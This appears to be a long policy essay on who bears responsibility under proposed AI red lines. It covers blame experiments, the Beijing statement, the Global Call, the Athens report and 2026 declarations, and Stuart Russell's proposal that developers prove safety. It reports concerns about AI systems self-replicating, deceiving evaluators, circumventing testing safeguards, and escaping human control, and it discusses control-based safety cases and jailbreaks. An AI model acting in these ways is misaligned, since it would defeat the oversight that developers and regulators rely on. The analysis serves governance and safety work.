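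The fourth study, with about 160 people, added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the developer knew from its tests that the system could attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, it had skipped the tests, and the AI chose the hacking itself. Participants judged the developer a major cause in both. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged. The causal and blame ratings of the user and the AI differed significantly between the two versions, but the developer's did not. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the situation the critics describe, and the company did not benefit from the AI's autonomy. However, the developer behaved badly in both versions, so the result might not hold for one that had tested carefully.

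*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021), an earlier survey experiment, found that when a system is fully autonomous rather than under human control, people hold its supervisor less responsible and the other parties who might be liable more responsible. As in the art experiment, autonomy seems to shift blame away from whoever is using the machine, and some of it falls on other people.

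Carro and Lagnado's last study provides some support for the critics. It split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and an agentic tool that carried it out. Participants gave the user who had asked only for money a blame score of 28, compared with 50 from earlier participants who had read about a single AI. Readers may blame the user less when a story contains more machinery. But the two scores came from people recruited for separate studies, and the last study's scenario did not include a developer.

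### When companies do escape blame

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that a company can benefit when a machine does the harm. Bigman and colleagues ran eight experiments with more than 3,900 people in Canada, Norway and the United States, according to a blog post, *We're More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*. In scenarios about gender discrimination in hiring, participants were less outraged, and less likely to find the company legally liable, when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human had. Companies also got less praise when an algorithm, rather than their employees, reduced inequality.

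The perception claim requires the company's blame to fall, not only the machine's to rise, and here the company's blame did fall. But *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* compares an algorithm with a person, not two descriptions of the same algorithm. The manuscript also suggests that people are less angry because they think a machine has no prejudiced motives, which is nearly the reverse of the critics' explanation. If so, the company benefits because the public sees its software as mindless, and describing the software as an agent with its own aims might even increase the outrage.

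In another experiment, participants were angrier about a biased hiring algorithm if male programmers had created it at a company known for sexist practices. This result supports the critics' proposal to name the people behind the system, even if the critics are wrong about the cause.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three studies with 1,153 participants on what makes people blame an AI, its developers and its users. Participants blamed both developers and users heavily. When the AI gave a simple explanation for its decision, blame for all three stayed the same unless the explanation was openly discriminatory. In that case, participants blamed developers and users more, but did not blame the AI more. How unfair or harmful the decision seemed also affected blame for the humans, but had little or no effect on blame for the AI. Blame for the AI depended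 on whether participants thought it made sense to blame a machine at all, and those who did blamed it as much as the humans.

If that is right, a law's wording would have little effect on how people blame machines unless it changed their general view of machines. In the third study, an attempt to change one part of that view, participants' beliefs about how autonomous the AI was, failed.

### Mock jurors

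Unlike most of these participants, a court has to assign all the fault to people or organisations that can pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a leaked manuscript and an AI that deleted business data. Each participant judged two cases and divided 100 percent of the legal fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again.

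In the first round, 36 percent of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. They later dealt with that share in different ways. In the manuscript case, three of them had started by giving the victim 10 points, the deploying company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. One moved the AI's 15 points to the deployer. Another scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, which left the deployer with 47. The third cut the deployer's share to 30 and raised the victim's to 25 and the user's to 45, so the victim would have lost compensation.

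Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" for cases where the AI's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user. On the assumption that the deployer should absorb all of the AI's fault, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73 percent). One juror expressed the principle behind this standard: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." Under a stricter test, which counts a leak only if the victim or user gained more than a proportional share, the figure was 27 percent.

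The leaks are a real concern for victims, but they are weaker evidence that naming the machine helps companies, because the experiment had no group of jurors who never had the option of blaming the AI. A juror who first gives an AI 15 percent and later gives the deployer 47 might have given the deployer 47 from the start without that option. The fault jurors gave the AI was also only weakly correlated with how much of a mind they saw in AI systems (about 0.1, and possibly zero). This conflicts with Joo's results, perhaps because Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems participants use every day, whereas Joo asked about the AI in the story.

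Nguyen and colleagues propose making careless deployers and users jointly and severally liable, much as the Future of Life Institute proposed for developers and deployers in 2023. This would help when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay. It would not help when blame shifts only to the victim, as it did in 24 percent of the judgements that blamed the AI.

### From vignettes to laws

These experiments all measure what people say after reading a few paragraphs, with nothing at stake. The studies that name a recruitment site used Mechanical Turk or Prolific, a similar service, and Joo notes that online samples tend to be more comfortable with technology than the general public. A single reading also can't show the effect of years of headlines about rogue AI, and the critics could reasonably say that they are worried about the habit of speech. In several experiments the human who might escape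 blame was an artist, a driver or some other user, and only a few included questions about a company.

Nobody in these experiments read a statute forbidding AI systems from doing something. The closest case was the last phase of the mock-juror study, in which the researchers taught some participants a compensation rule that could sharply change what the victim received. The rule seldom changed their findings, since the fault crossed the relevant threshold in only 10 of 258 judgements. The participants were also not judges, regulators or legislators.

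A direct test would be easy to run. One group would read a law that prohibits AI systems from copying themselves, and another would read a law that prohibits developers from releasing systems that copy themselves. Both groups would then learn that a company's model had copied itself, and would rate on separate scales how much the company was to blame and how large a fine it deserved.

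## The Beijing statement and the Global Call for AI Red Lines

Drafters of red lines have already used both of those wordings, sometimes for the same prohibition. Scientists and campaigners produced the three main texts between March 2024 and February 2026. The grammatical subject of each sentence matters here, and so does who would have to act if a government adopted it.

### The Beijing statement

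The earliest text came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The Beijing Academy of AI and the Safe AI Forum, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, hosted the group in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Participants included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and the governance scholars Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield.

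The participants agreed on five red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. None should act to gain undue power and influence, or substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. None should be able to carry out on its own cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or comparable damage. None should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

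Every one of these rules has a machine as its subject, so the critics are right about the wording. But three of the five forbid an ability. A system that can copy itself breaks the rule even if it never makes a copy, so the breach happens when a company builds the system, before the machine has done anything it could be blamed for. The rule on power-seeking is different because it forbids something the system does. The rule on weapons includes the odd requirement that no AI system should violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. Only states are parties to those treaties, so software cannot violate them.

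In the roadmap that follows the list, the signatories wanted states to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, and regulators to adopt matching rules against crossing the lines. A country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. Their most important point for the dispute over responsibility was that the "onus should be on developers" to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will stay within the limits, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. IDAIS also asked developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

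The signatories say who must show that a system will not cross a red line, but not who is liable if a developer makes a convincing case and the system crosses one anyway. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents that hosts a copy of the statement, classifies it as applying mainly to governments rather than the private sector. That seems fair, since the statement gives companies only a burden of proof and a spending target.

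The organisers reworded the red lines within a week. In *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), FAR.AI summarised them as a call for prohibiting "the development of AI systems" that can replicate, seek power or deceive their creators. This turned a rule about what systems should be able to do into a rule against building them, with little change in substance, which supports the proponents' view that the two forms are interchangeable. The summary still doesn't mention developers, though a ban on development can hardly apply to anyone else.

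### The Global Call and its FAQ

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations have signed it. The signatories ask governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The appeal is a few sentences long and contains no specific red line.

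The Global Call for AI Red Lines makes AI the actor in its passages about danger. AI could "far surpass human capabilities" and escalate risks from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment. The sentence that best fits the critics' complaint is that some systems have already behaved deceptively, and yet "these systems are being given more autonomy" to act and make decisions. The passive voice leaves out who is giving them that autonomy, presumably the companies that sell the systems and the customers who switch them on. Governments are the subject of the sentence about remedies. Companies appear once, where the signatories say that the red lines should make "all advanced AI providers" accountable to shared thresholds.

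The organisers list their examples in a set of frequently asked questions. The four that concern behaviours would prohibit the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, the deployment of systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction, the development and deployment of systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without authorisation, and the development of systems that nobody can switch off once people have lost control of them. Releasing, deploying and developing are things that companies and states do. The best-known red-lines campaign therefore words its behaviour prohibitions almost as the critics would like, but it does not say who is releasing, deploying or developing the systems.

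The Global Call's self-replication example also differs from the Beijing version in content. The Beijing scientists required human approval and assistance, whereas the Global Call's organisers require only explicit human authorisation. Suppose a company tells its model to design a better successor and then leaves it alone for a month. The company has authorised the work but hasn't assisted with it, so the model would break the Beijing rule but not the Global Call's. The model did as it was told, and the company chose to take people out of the work. A rule against unauthorised self-improvement doesn't cover that choice.

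Signatories speak about AI in very different ways. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote that AI is the first technology that can "make decisions by itself". Yi Zeng, head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, wrote that red lines need "unity of knowing and acting, both from human and from AI". This is close to what Gebru meant by asking the machine to be ethical. Tim Clement-Jones, a British peer, called on policymakers and AI developers to wake up.

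The organisers endorse no particular red line because they expect scientists and diplomats to settle the definitions. This makes it hard to judge the call on the legal claim. A government could write a version of any example so weak that it binds hardly anyone, and say it had done what the signatories asked.

### The Athens report

The Future Society continued the work on definitions at the Athens Roundtable, a conference held in London on 4 December 2025. Seventy-six experts from 16 countries, including people from AI companies and government safety institutes, discussed red lines in a closed session. The organisation's report on the session, published in February 2026, presents the lines as ideas with notable support because the participants did not reach full consensus.

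The participants worded some prohibitions as rules for AI systems and others as rules for people. They wanted AI systems "strictly prohibited from guiding, encouraging, or reinforcing" ideas of self-harm, which reads like an order to the software. They also wanted systems "strictly forbidden" from helping people to develop chemical or biological weapons, which they explained as meaning technical guardrails, and people have to build those. Other proposals concerned human decisions, such as barring highly persuasive systems from public release and denying advanced models access to the hardware that hosts them. The participants also condemned "secret loyalty", meaning that someone has covertly designed a system to serve its provider instead of its user. Although loyalty is a human trait, this criticism is plainly directed at the designer.

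The participants aimed their enforcement proposals at companies. Since several AI firms have published their own limits, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, regulators could start by measuring whether the firms keep to them. But a company can rewrite its own policy, which may be why participants also wanted developers to record their commitments in a tamper-proof form before deployment. They also proposed that licensed outside organisations check models against safety requirements set by governments, and that companies whose models fail could lose their operating licence.

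| Text | Clause | Grammatical subject | Party bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | No self-copying without human approval and assistance | AI system | None named |
| Beijing statement | Proof that systems will not cross the lines | The onus | Developers |
| Beijing statement | Matching rules across countries | Domestic regulators | Regulators |
| Global Call | Agreement by the end of 2026 | The signatories ("We urge") | Governments |
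| Global Call, FAQ | No systems capable of unauthorised replication | None ("Prohibiting") | By implication, whoever develops or deploys them |
| Athens report | No encouragement of self-harm | AI systems | None named |
| Athens report | No monitoring of people for their political beliefs | AI systems ("must not be used") | By implication, whoever uses them |

### One prohibition rewritten as a duty

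Russell and his co-authors wrote the shortest version of the self-replication rule, that AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves. As a duty, it might read like this:

> Before releasing an AI system or running it outside a sealed test, a developer must show the regulator that the system cannot copy itself to another computer unless a person approves that copy. The evidence must come from tests that an independent evaluator has repeated. If the system copies itself without approval, the developer must pay for the damage.

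The longer version specifies who must comply, when, with what evidence, and who pays. It also covers systems that a company uses only internally, which a rule about products on sale would miss. Stop the Race to Replace Humans' campaign declaration, *Say No To Reckless AI*, falls between the shorter and longer versions. Its rule that AI systems "must not be designed so that they can self-replicate" implies a designer but requires no evidence and sets no penalty.

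Campaigners could reasonably answer that negotiators start from principles, and that nobody would sign an appeal written like a licensing regulation. But some of the choices that a short appeal leaves out are difficult, and its supporters may disagree about them.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, are an example. Suppose a company shows that its model cannot copy itself and then publishes it. A student strips out the safeguards and connects the model to new tools, a hosting firm runs the result, and it spreads to other computers. If the law treats anyone who modifies a model as a developer, the duty falls on the student, who could never carry out the required tests or pay for the damage. If the original company has to answer for later modifications, it must show beforehand that nobody could turn its model into one that copies itself. It probably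 can't, so the rule would stop companies from publishing the weights of capable models. Supporters of red lines would be divided over that result. *AI governance through global red lines* calls for systems to resist "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its limits, but anyone who can edit the parameters can remove those limits without a jailbreak.

States can be developers too. If an army builds the self-copying system, the regulator in the rewritten rule has to license and perhaps fine its own government. Legislators usually avoid this problem by exempting defence. The Athens participants expected governments and AI companies to try to get around the lines by citing national security and claiming that superficial human oversight was enough. The phrase "No AI system", read literally, has the advantage of covering an army's system as well as a company's, but it leaves open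 who would enforce the rule against the army.

Finally, the developer may be unknown. Someone might upload a model anonymously, or investigators might find a copy running on hijacked servers and be unable to trace it. Nobody can enforce a duty on developers in these cases. Registering large training runs, as the Beijing scientists proposed, would make such cases rarer, though probably not for small models that hobbyists have altered. The Athens participants wanted companies that rent out computing power to log large AI workloads. A legislator could go further and require hosts to shut down any system whose developer they can't name.

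In this last case it can help to apply the rule to the thing itself. American admiralty law allows a court to treat a ship as the defendant. An unpaid supplier can ask the court to seize the vessel in port, even if the owner is abroad or hard to find, and the owner must then come forward or lose the ship. Judges have long personified ships to make owners pay. The comparison is limited because a ship is worth money, while a stray copy of a model would do little to compensate anyone. Still, a regulator could use a prohibition on the system's behaviour to have it switched off before finding out whose it was.

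### From a treaty to a company

The Global Call's organisers ultimately want a treaty, and treaties bind states. A company such as OpenAI can't be a party to a treaty, so it can't breach one. A treaty constrains companies only if a state joins it and passes a law that tells companies what to do, and a regulator enforces that law.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member state promises never to develop or use chemical weapons, and to forbid everyone on its territory to do so, with criminal penalties. A treaty on AI red lines would need both promises, one for states and one for private developers, since governments build AI systems as well as regulating them. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes much the same arrangement. Governments would write the agreement into domestic law, license advanced systems, order safety audits and impose severe penalties, while an international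 body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would verify compliance.

The critics' legal claim is strongest at the second of these steps. If the treaty contained only the sentence "no AI system should be able to copy itself", one country might make developers liable for any breach and another might punish only the users responsible. Both could claim to have carried out the treaty, and developers would have a reason to move to the second country. The organisers want a treaty partly to prevent such a race to the bottom, so leaving open whom it binds would undermine their aim. The Athens participants also warned that governments might add loopholes when they turn an agreement into national law.

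A treaty may not be the only way to regulate companies worldwide. At an AI Safety Connect event during the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Nick Moës of The Future Society argued that rules in California and the EU were already making firms adapt their models worldwide. The reasoning, according to El Cronista's *UN: AI experts demand independent inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms*, is that training a frontier model costs so much that companies will follow the strictest standard rather than build a separate version for each jurisdiction. If so, whom those laws hold responsible may matter more than the wording of any international appeal.

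### What states agreed about weapons

In 2019 the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. They agreed that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and that policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology. This wording is about as strong as the critics could ask for, and none of the three red-line texts is as direct. The Global Call's organisers come closest in their example about lethal autonomous weapons, where they would require "clear human accountability", but they don't repeat the phrase for self-replication or cyberattacks.

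The 2019 principles are not legally binding, however, and they forbid no weapon, so a general can accept all eleven and still field an autonomous drone. They also don't settle which human is accountable, which was the difficulty Sparrow encountered. The Athens participants were stricter. They argued that a person should have to confirm every lethal attack, because the most advanced systems are so hard to understand that victims generally can't hold a human to account afterwards. They admitted that inspectors would struggle to tell a real decision from approval given without thought.

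Red-line drafters could still borrow the sentence without giving anything up. It would let them make clear to courts and legislators that a rule about a machine isn't meant to excuse the people behind it. They would still need to specify who must follow the rule.

### Critics and replies

Most of the criticism described so far was not about the Beijing statement or the Global Call. The DAIR statement replied to the pause letter almost a year before the Beijing meeting. Khlaaf disputed OpenAI's account of a break-in, and Brookings discussed the vocabulary of law and public debate in general. AI Now, DAIR, Access Now, European Digital Rights and Amnesty International are not listed as organisational signatories of the Global Call, but they may have disagreed with it, had no interest in it or not been asked. Kate Crawford, who co-founded AI Now, signed as an individual. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a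 group that defends freedom of expression, has written about when to call for red lines on the use of AI, the type that critics of behaviour prohibitions accept. The case against these two texts therefore mostly has to be inferred from a general argument, which fits some clauses much better than others.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* gives the organisers' fullest answer to that argument. It describes forbidden behaviours as things systems might do "as a result of design flaws", which puts the fault with the designer. Under its proposal, policymakers, regulators and experts must define each line precisely enough to test. Developers must then show that their systems comply, and redesign them if they can't. The proponents say the makers of today's language models probably couldn't show this.

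They would not rely on punishment alone, since they think it can't deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control. A company that must prove its case before release has more to do than one that only has to pay afterwards. A critic who mainly wants companies to pay might still worry that payment becomes secondary, but the Global Call's organisers also want severe penalties.

The reply is less convincing as a description of how the organisers talk. At the September event, Moës and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI attributed the absence of a catastrophe so far to chance or to the models pursuing very specific objectives. They also said the models had shown they could deceive, manipulate and self-replicate. The critics consider such language harmful however the red lines are drafted. In the same discussion, though, the experts pointed out that independent researchers, not the technology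 companies, had discovered breaches in Australia's public healthcare system.

### Who must act in the 2026 statements

Three international texts from the autumn of 2026 show whether drafting has changed since Beijing. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the first, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September. The twenty-two leaders and ministers who signed it wrote that they had recently seen AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities" and gaining unauthorised access to real-world systems. They did not say whose systems these were.

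Their demands are more precise about who should act. They ask companies to develop safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. "Mandatory" is an odd word in a request to companies, because only a legislature could require the tests. The leaders also did not say who should pay for damage. As the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the call is not binding and sets no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

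The leaders had avoided the word "rogue", but The Straits Times, in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, paraphrased them as noting cases in which AI systems "have gone rogue". The article also named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as the companies whose systems were involved, so readers still learned which companies to question.

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the leaders' call but wanted more pressure on the companies. In Brakel (2026), *We must pressure AI companies*, he insisted that any new arrangement must not include governments "building a liability shield for these companies". He also urged countries to press companies to limit "the use of recursive self improvement", meaning AI that builds better versions of itself. By writing "the use of", Brakel describes this process as something a company chooses to do, although it sounds like something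 machines do alone.

The second text, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), urges countries to limit the same process, recursive self-improvement. AI Safety Connect issued it with CeSIA and The Future Society on 24 September. It opens by warning that advanced AI "could escape human control", then tells governments they "must act swiftly". The organisers of the Global Call were therefore asking for a limit on self-improvement itself, not only the unauthorised kind.

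Some supporters of red lines have gone further and criticised a company by name. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute, whose president Max Tegmark signed the Global Call, published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

The third text came from a meeting President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch list of signatories has nine states, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six states and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed by then.

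This is the clearest of the texts covered here about who should do what. The signatories affirm that everyone involved in AI is responsible and accountable "based on their role", and list separate commitments for policymakers and developers. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Policymakers recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, partly to protect the people harmed and partly to give AI companies legal certainty.

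The declaration uses weaker verbs on difficult subjects. On open-weight models, the developers only "acknowledge" the risk that others will remove the safeguards and the importance of addressing it while keeping the benefits of open release. The declaration sets no red lines, so nobody promises to stop anything if a model crosses one. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

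CeSIA, which helps to run the Global Call, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc. Critics of red lines would have little to object to in its wording, since people and companies are the grammatical subject of nearly every commitment. The Beijing scientists wrote about machines, but they wanted developers to prove that their systems would stay within the limits. In Paris, developers agreed to support outside evaluation of their models "where appropriate".

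## Stuart Russell's proposal that developers prove their systems safe

In December 2023, Stuart Russell proposed in his *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) to a US Senate forum on AI that developers rigorously demonstrate to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them. He said governments regulate medicines, aviation and nuclear power this way. The Beijing scientists put the same burden on developers three months later.

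The title of Russell's paper on the idea, *Make AI safe or make safe AI?*, contrasts two ways of working. According to Creative Collaboration's *‘AI red lines’ campaign launches at U.N. Here’s what they might be* (2025), a repost of a Mashable article, he thinks companies now build a system first and then try to reduce its unacceptable behaviour. He would have them design systems to exclude that behaviour from the start. In a talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), he compared current practice to trying to make safe whatever is inside an alien spaceship that has landed on Earth.

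### From forbidden behaviours to a duty

Russell wants developers to prove that their systems will not engage in a short list of plainly unacceptable behaviours, because he thinks "safe" is too vague to define for AI. Safety is easier to define for an aeroplane, he told Handelsblatt (2026), since it should not touch the ground unless somebody wants it to. An AI system has countless uses and as many ways of doing harm. The behaviours listed in the Senate statement were copying itself, breaking into other computers, divulging classified information and defaming real people. The paper's list replaces divulging classified information with giving instructions for making biological weapons.

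The definitions have to survive heavy lobbying by the companies, and ideally they would be clear enough for software to detect a breach. Some candidates are not that clear. Russell and his co-authors concede in their World Economic Forum article that whether advice counts as help with a weapon depends on what the user intends and already knows.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* recommends drafting a red line by describing conduct that is definitely acceptable and conduct that definitely is not, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. For self-copying, a backup that an engineer schedules would be acceptable, and a model that copies itself onto a stranger's server would not. The grey area might include an agent that starts a second instance of itself to finish a user's task sooner. The paper says "power-seeking" will probably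 be much harder to define, because a system might gather extra computing power for a harmless purpose.

A list of forbidden behaviours will always miss something. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) criticises red lines that forbid particular outputs, such as instructions for making a controlled drug, because regulators discover each new danger only after it has appeared. Russell's categories are broader, since a ban on breaking into computers covers every method, but they would still miss a kind of harm nobody had thought of. He accepts this and calls his requirements necessary but not sufficient for safety.

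The developer then has to prove compliance, and Russell and his co-authors suggest doing so with a safety case, a term from defence and engineering for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make: that the system cannot do the forbidden thing ("inability"), that it could but safeguards would prevent it ("control"), that it could get past the safeguards but reliably does not try ("trustworthiness"), or that other AI systems with a good record judge it to be safe ("deference"). Deference should concern critics of red lines most, since a company would be citing one machine's judgement as its reason for releasing another. But the company would still have made the claim to the regulator and would have to defend it.

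If a system crosses a line anyway, Russell wants it removed from the market immediately, possibly with a fine for the provider. He would also require a detector that nobody can remove and an off switch. Every copy of an open-source system would have to register itself and contain code that lets the regulator shut it down.

Anyone able to strip the safeguards out of a downloaded model could probably strip out that code too. By 2024 Russell wanted computers, which normally run almost any software they receive, to check that each program came with a mathematical proof of its safety and to refuse to run it otherwise. The technique, called proof-carrying code, dates from the 1990s. It would place part of the duty on chip makers. Nobody has yet produced such a proof for a large language model.

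### Rules about performance

A nuclear regulator can limit the probability of a meltdown without specifying how to build the reactor. The operator must prove that its plant meets the limit before switching it on, even if nobody yet knows how to design a plant that reliable. Aviation authorities also set standards for what an aircraft may do in flight, which the manufacturer must meet to get a certificate. Like the building-code rule about roofs, such a standard describes the product, but its maker is responsible for meeting it.

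Requiring approval before release largely solves the problem of rules that don't specify who must follow them. Whoever wants to release a system must first present evidence that it is safe, and uncertainty counts against them. When a law only punishes breaches, someone must first identify who was responsible, and a company can argue that it was someone else.

Russell's proposal also weakens the excuse that Matthias's responsibility gap might give developers. Matthias argued that nobody could be blamed for what learning machines did, because their makers could not predict it. Under a duty of proof, a developer who says "we could not have predicted this" admits to releasing a system without the evidence the law required. The gap would reappear only if the evidence was good by any reasonable standard and the system still did something prohibited. Strict liability could cover that case.

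Russell achieves this without being careful about anthropomorphism. In the 2024 talk he said that training a model to imitate people probably gives it goals that it will pursue "on [its] own account", and he gave the example of chatbots that try to persuade users to marry them. But he also said that the difficulty of proving these systems safe is "caused by the technology direction that the companies have chosen". Gebru and her co-authors would object to the first remark but agree with the second.

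### How many clean tests make a proof

Suppose a developer tries to prove by testing alone that its system almost never copies itself without permission. If each trial independently has a probability *p* of a breach, the probability of *n* trials in a row without a breach is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After such a run, the developer can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any *p* that would have made the run less than 5 percent likely. The cut-off is where (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For small *p* this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

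Three hundred clean trials therefore show that the breach rate is below about 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million. If each trial occupies an agent for an hour, that is more than 3,400 years of work, or four months with 10,000 copies running at once. If the system breaches the rule once, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the developer needs about 47 million trials with no second breach to show the same limit.

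Even that rate may be too high. At one breach per ten million tasks, a system that performs a billion tasks a day would commit about a hundred breaches daily.

A worse problem is that the result applies only to conditions like those in the trials. A developer could run thirty million ordinary requests without a breach and learn almost nothing about what happens when someone tries to cause one. People find jailbreaks by searching for them, and a hacker who finds a phrase that gets past the safeguards can use it every time. Proponents of global red lines conclude that statistical error bounds are not enough, and that a developer must ensure good behaviour for essentially all human inputs. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves in tests as it will after release, which is why the Beijing scientists included a red line against systems that can mislead their evaluators.

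Aviation has the same difficulty. Regulators expect failures that would destroy a large airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and proving that by flying would take three billion hours without an accident. Manufacturers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If a plane has three independent hydraulic systems, and each fails once in a thousand flight hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testing each system for about three thousand hours without a failure would support that claim, provided that nothing can disable all three at once.

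Engineers can do this because they understand the parts and how they fit together. Russell complains that people can inspect the billions of internal parameters in a large language model but can't make sense of them, so there are no known failure rates to multiply. He would prefer to build AI from components that engineers understand. He also suggests systems that only choose the next valid step in a mathematical argument, which he thinks would be reasonably easy to prove safe. He admits that his own main alternative, machines designed to be uncertain about what people want and therefore to defer to them, is still some distance from replacing ChatGPT.

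### A ban by another name

If no developer can prove that a large language model is safe, a law that demands the proof will either remove every chatbot from sale or go unenforced. Creative Collaboration reports that Russell himself believes no such model can demonstrate compliance with even his four red lines.

Russell answers that this is the industry's problem. In the 2024 talk he imagined that the aviation industry had given up on the Wright brothers' machine and bred larger and larger birds instead. Once the birds could carry passengers, the breeders applied to the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which refused to certify them because in tests they ate the passengers or dropped them in the ocean. Nobody would call the FAA's standard unreasonable because birds can't meet it. The Verge Today quotes Russell as saying at a briefing for the Global Call that companies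 "can comply by not building AGI" until they know how to make it safe. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that at least matches humans in every area.

But the story ends with the breeders lobbying Congress and getting rid of the regulations. The objectors expect roughly the same for AI. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and a legislature would probably change its new safety law if it found that the law would shut down every chatbot.

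The number of systems banned would depend heavily on which red lines were chosen. Almost any chatbot can defame someone, so a rule requiring near-certainty that a system won't do so would ban nearly all of them. A small model that can't operate a computer obviously can't copy itself to another one, and its developer could prove that cheaply. A duty of proof limited to self-copying and break-ins would therefore leave weak models on sale and stop only those capable of such acts. It would still ban some of the most valuable products in the world, but far fewer products than a rule that covered defamation.

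Legislators could also ask for less than near-certainty. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring developers to present evidence that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds that a regulator sets. A regulator could begin with a threshold that companies can meet with effort, then tighten it. However, the regulator might settle for whatever companies already do. Russell would probably not accept that, since he told Handelsblatt that a rule is effective only if obeying it necessarily brings the risk down to an acceptable level.

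### Approval as an excuse

A company whose system had passed might use that result to defend itself against lawsuits. This has worked in medicine, one of Russell's comparisons. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled against Charles Riegel, who had sued Medtronic after its balloon catheter burst in his artery, because the device had gone through the federal regulator's strictest review and state courts could not impose different requirements on it. But a year later the court ruled for Diana Levine, who had lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. It let her keep the damages she had won from the drug's maker, although the regulator had approved the label. Congress had barred conflicting state requirements for medical devices but not for prescription drugs.

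Whether a duty of proof shields developers from liability therefore depends on how legislators write the rest of the statute. Critics who fear such a shield can ask for a clause saying that compliance is no defence. Russell says his red lines are insufficient for safety, which would support that clause. For example, a certificate that a chatbot cannot copy itself is irrelevant if its medical advice caused the harm.

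### Who chooses the test

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers commit to not deploying future systems until a safety case has passed internal review. That is sensible for a company while no law exists, but as a legal standard it would let the company both design the test and judge the result. A developer could then get thirty million clean trials by making the trials easy enough.

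Aviation is less reassuring on this point than Russell's comparison suggests. The FAA let Boeing employees approve much of the 737 MAX on the agency's behalf before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Supporters of a duty of proof would not let developers define the red lines or set the thresholds, but this does not settle who chooses the tests. Someone other than the developer should choose at least some of the test conditions and keep them secret until the test. Otherwise, the evidence will cover only the conditions the developer thought of or was willing to consider.

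### What companies and legislators proposed in November 2026

Some of these questions reached American politics after the midterm elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027 (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called in June for AI regulation modelled on the FAA. He wanted the release of models that fell short of high safety standards to be "blocked or reversed" (quoted in Axios, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*).

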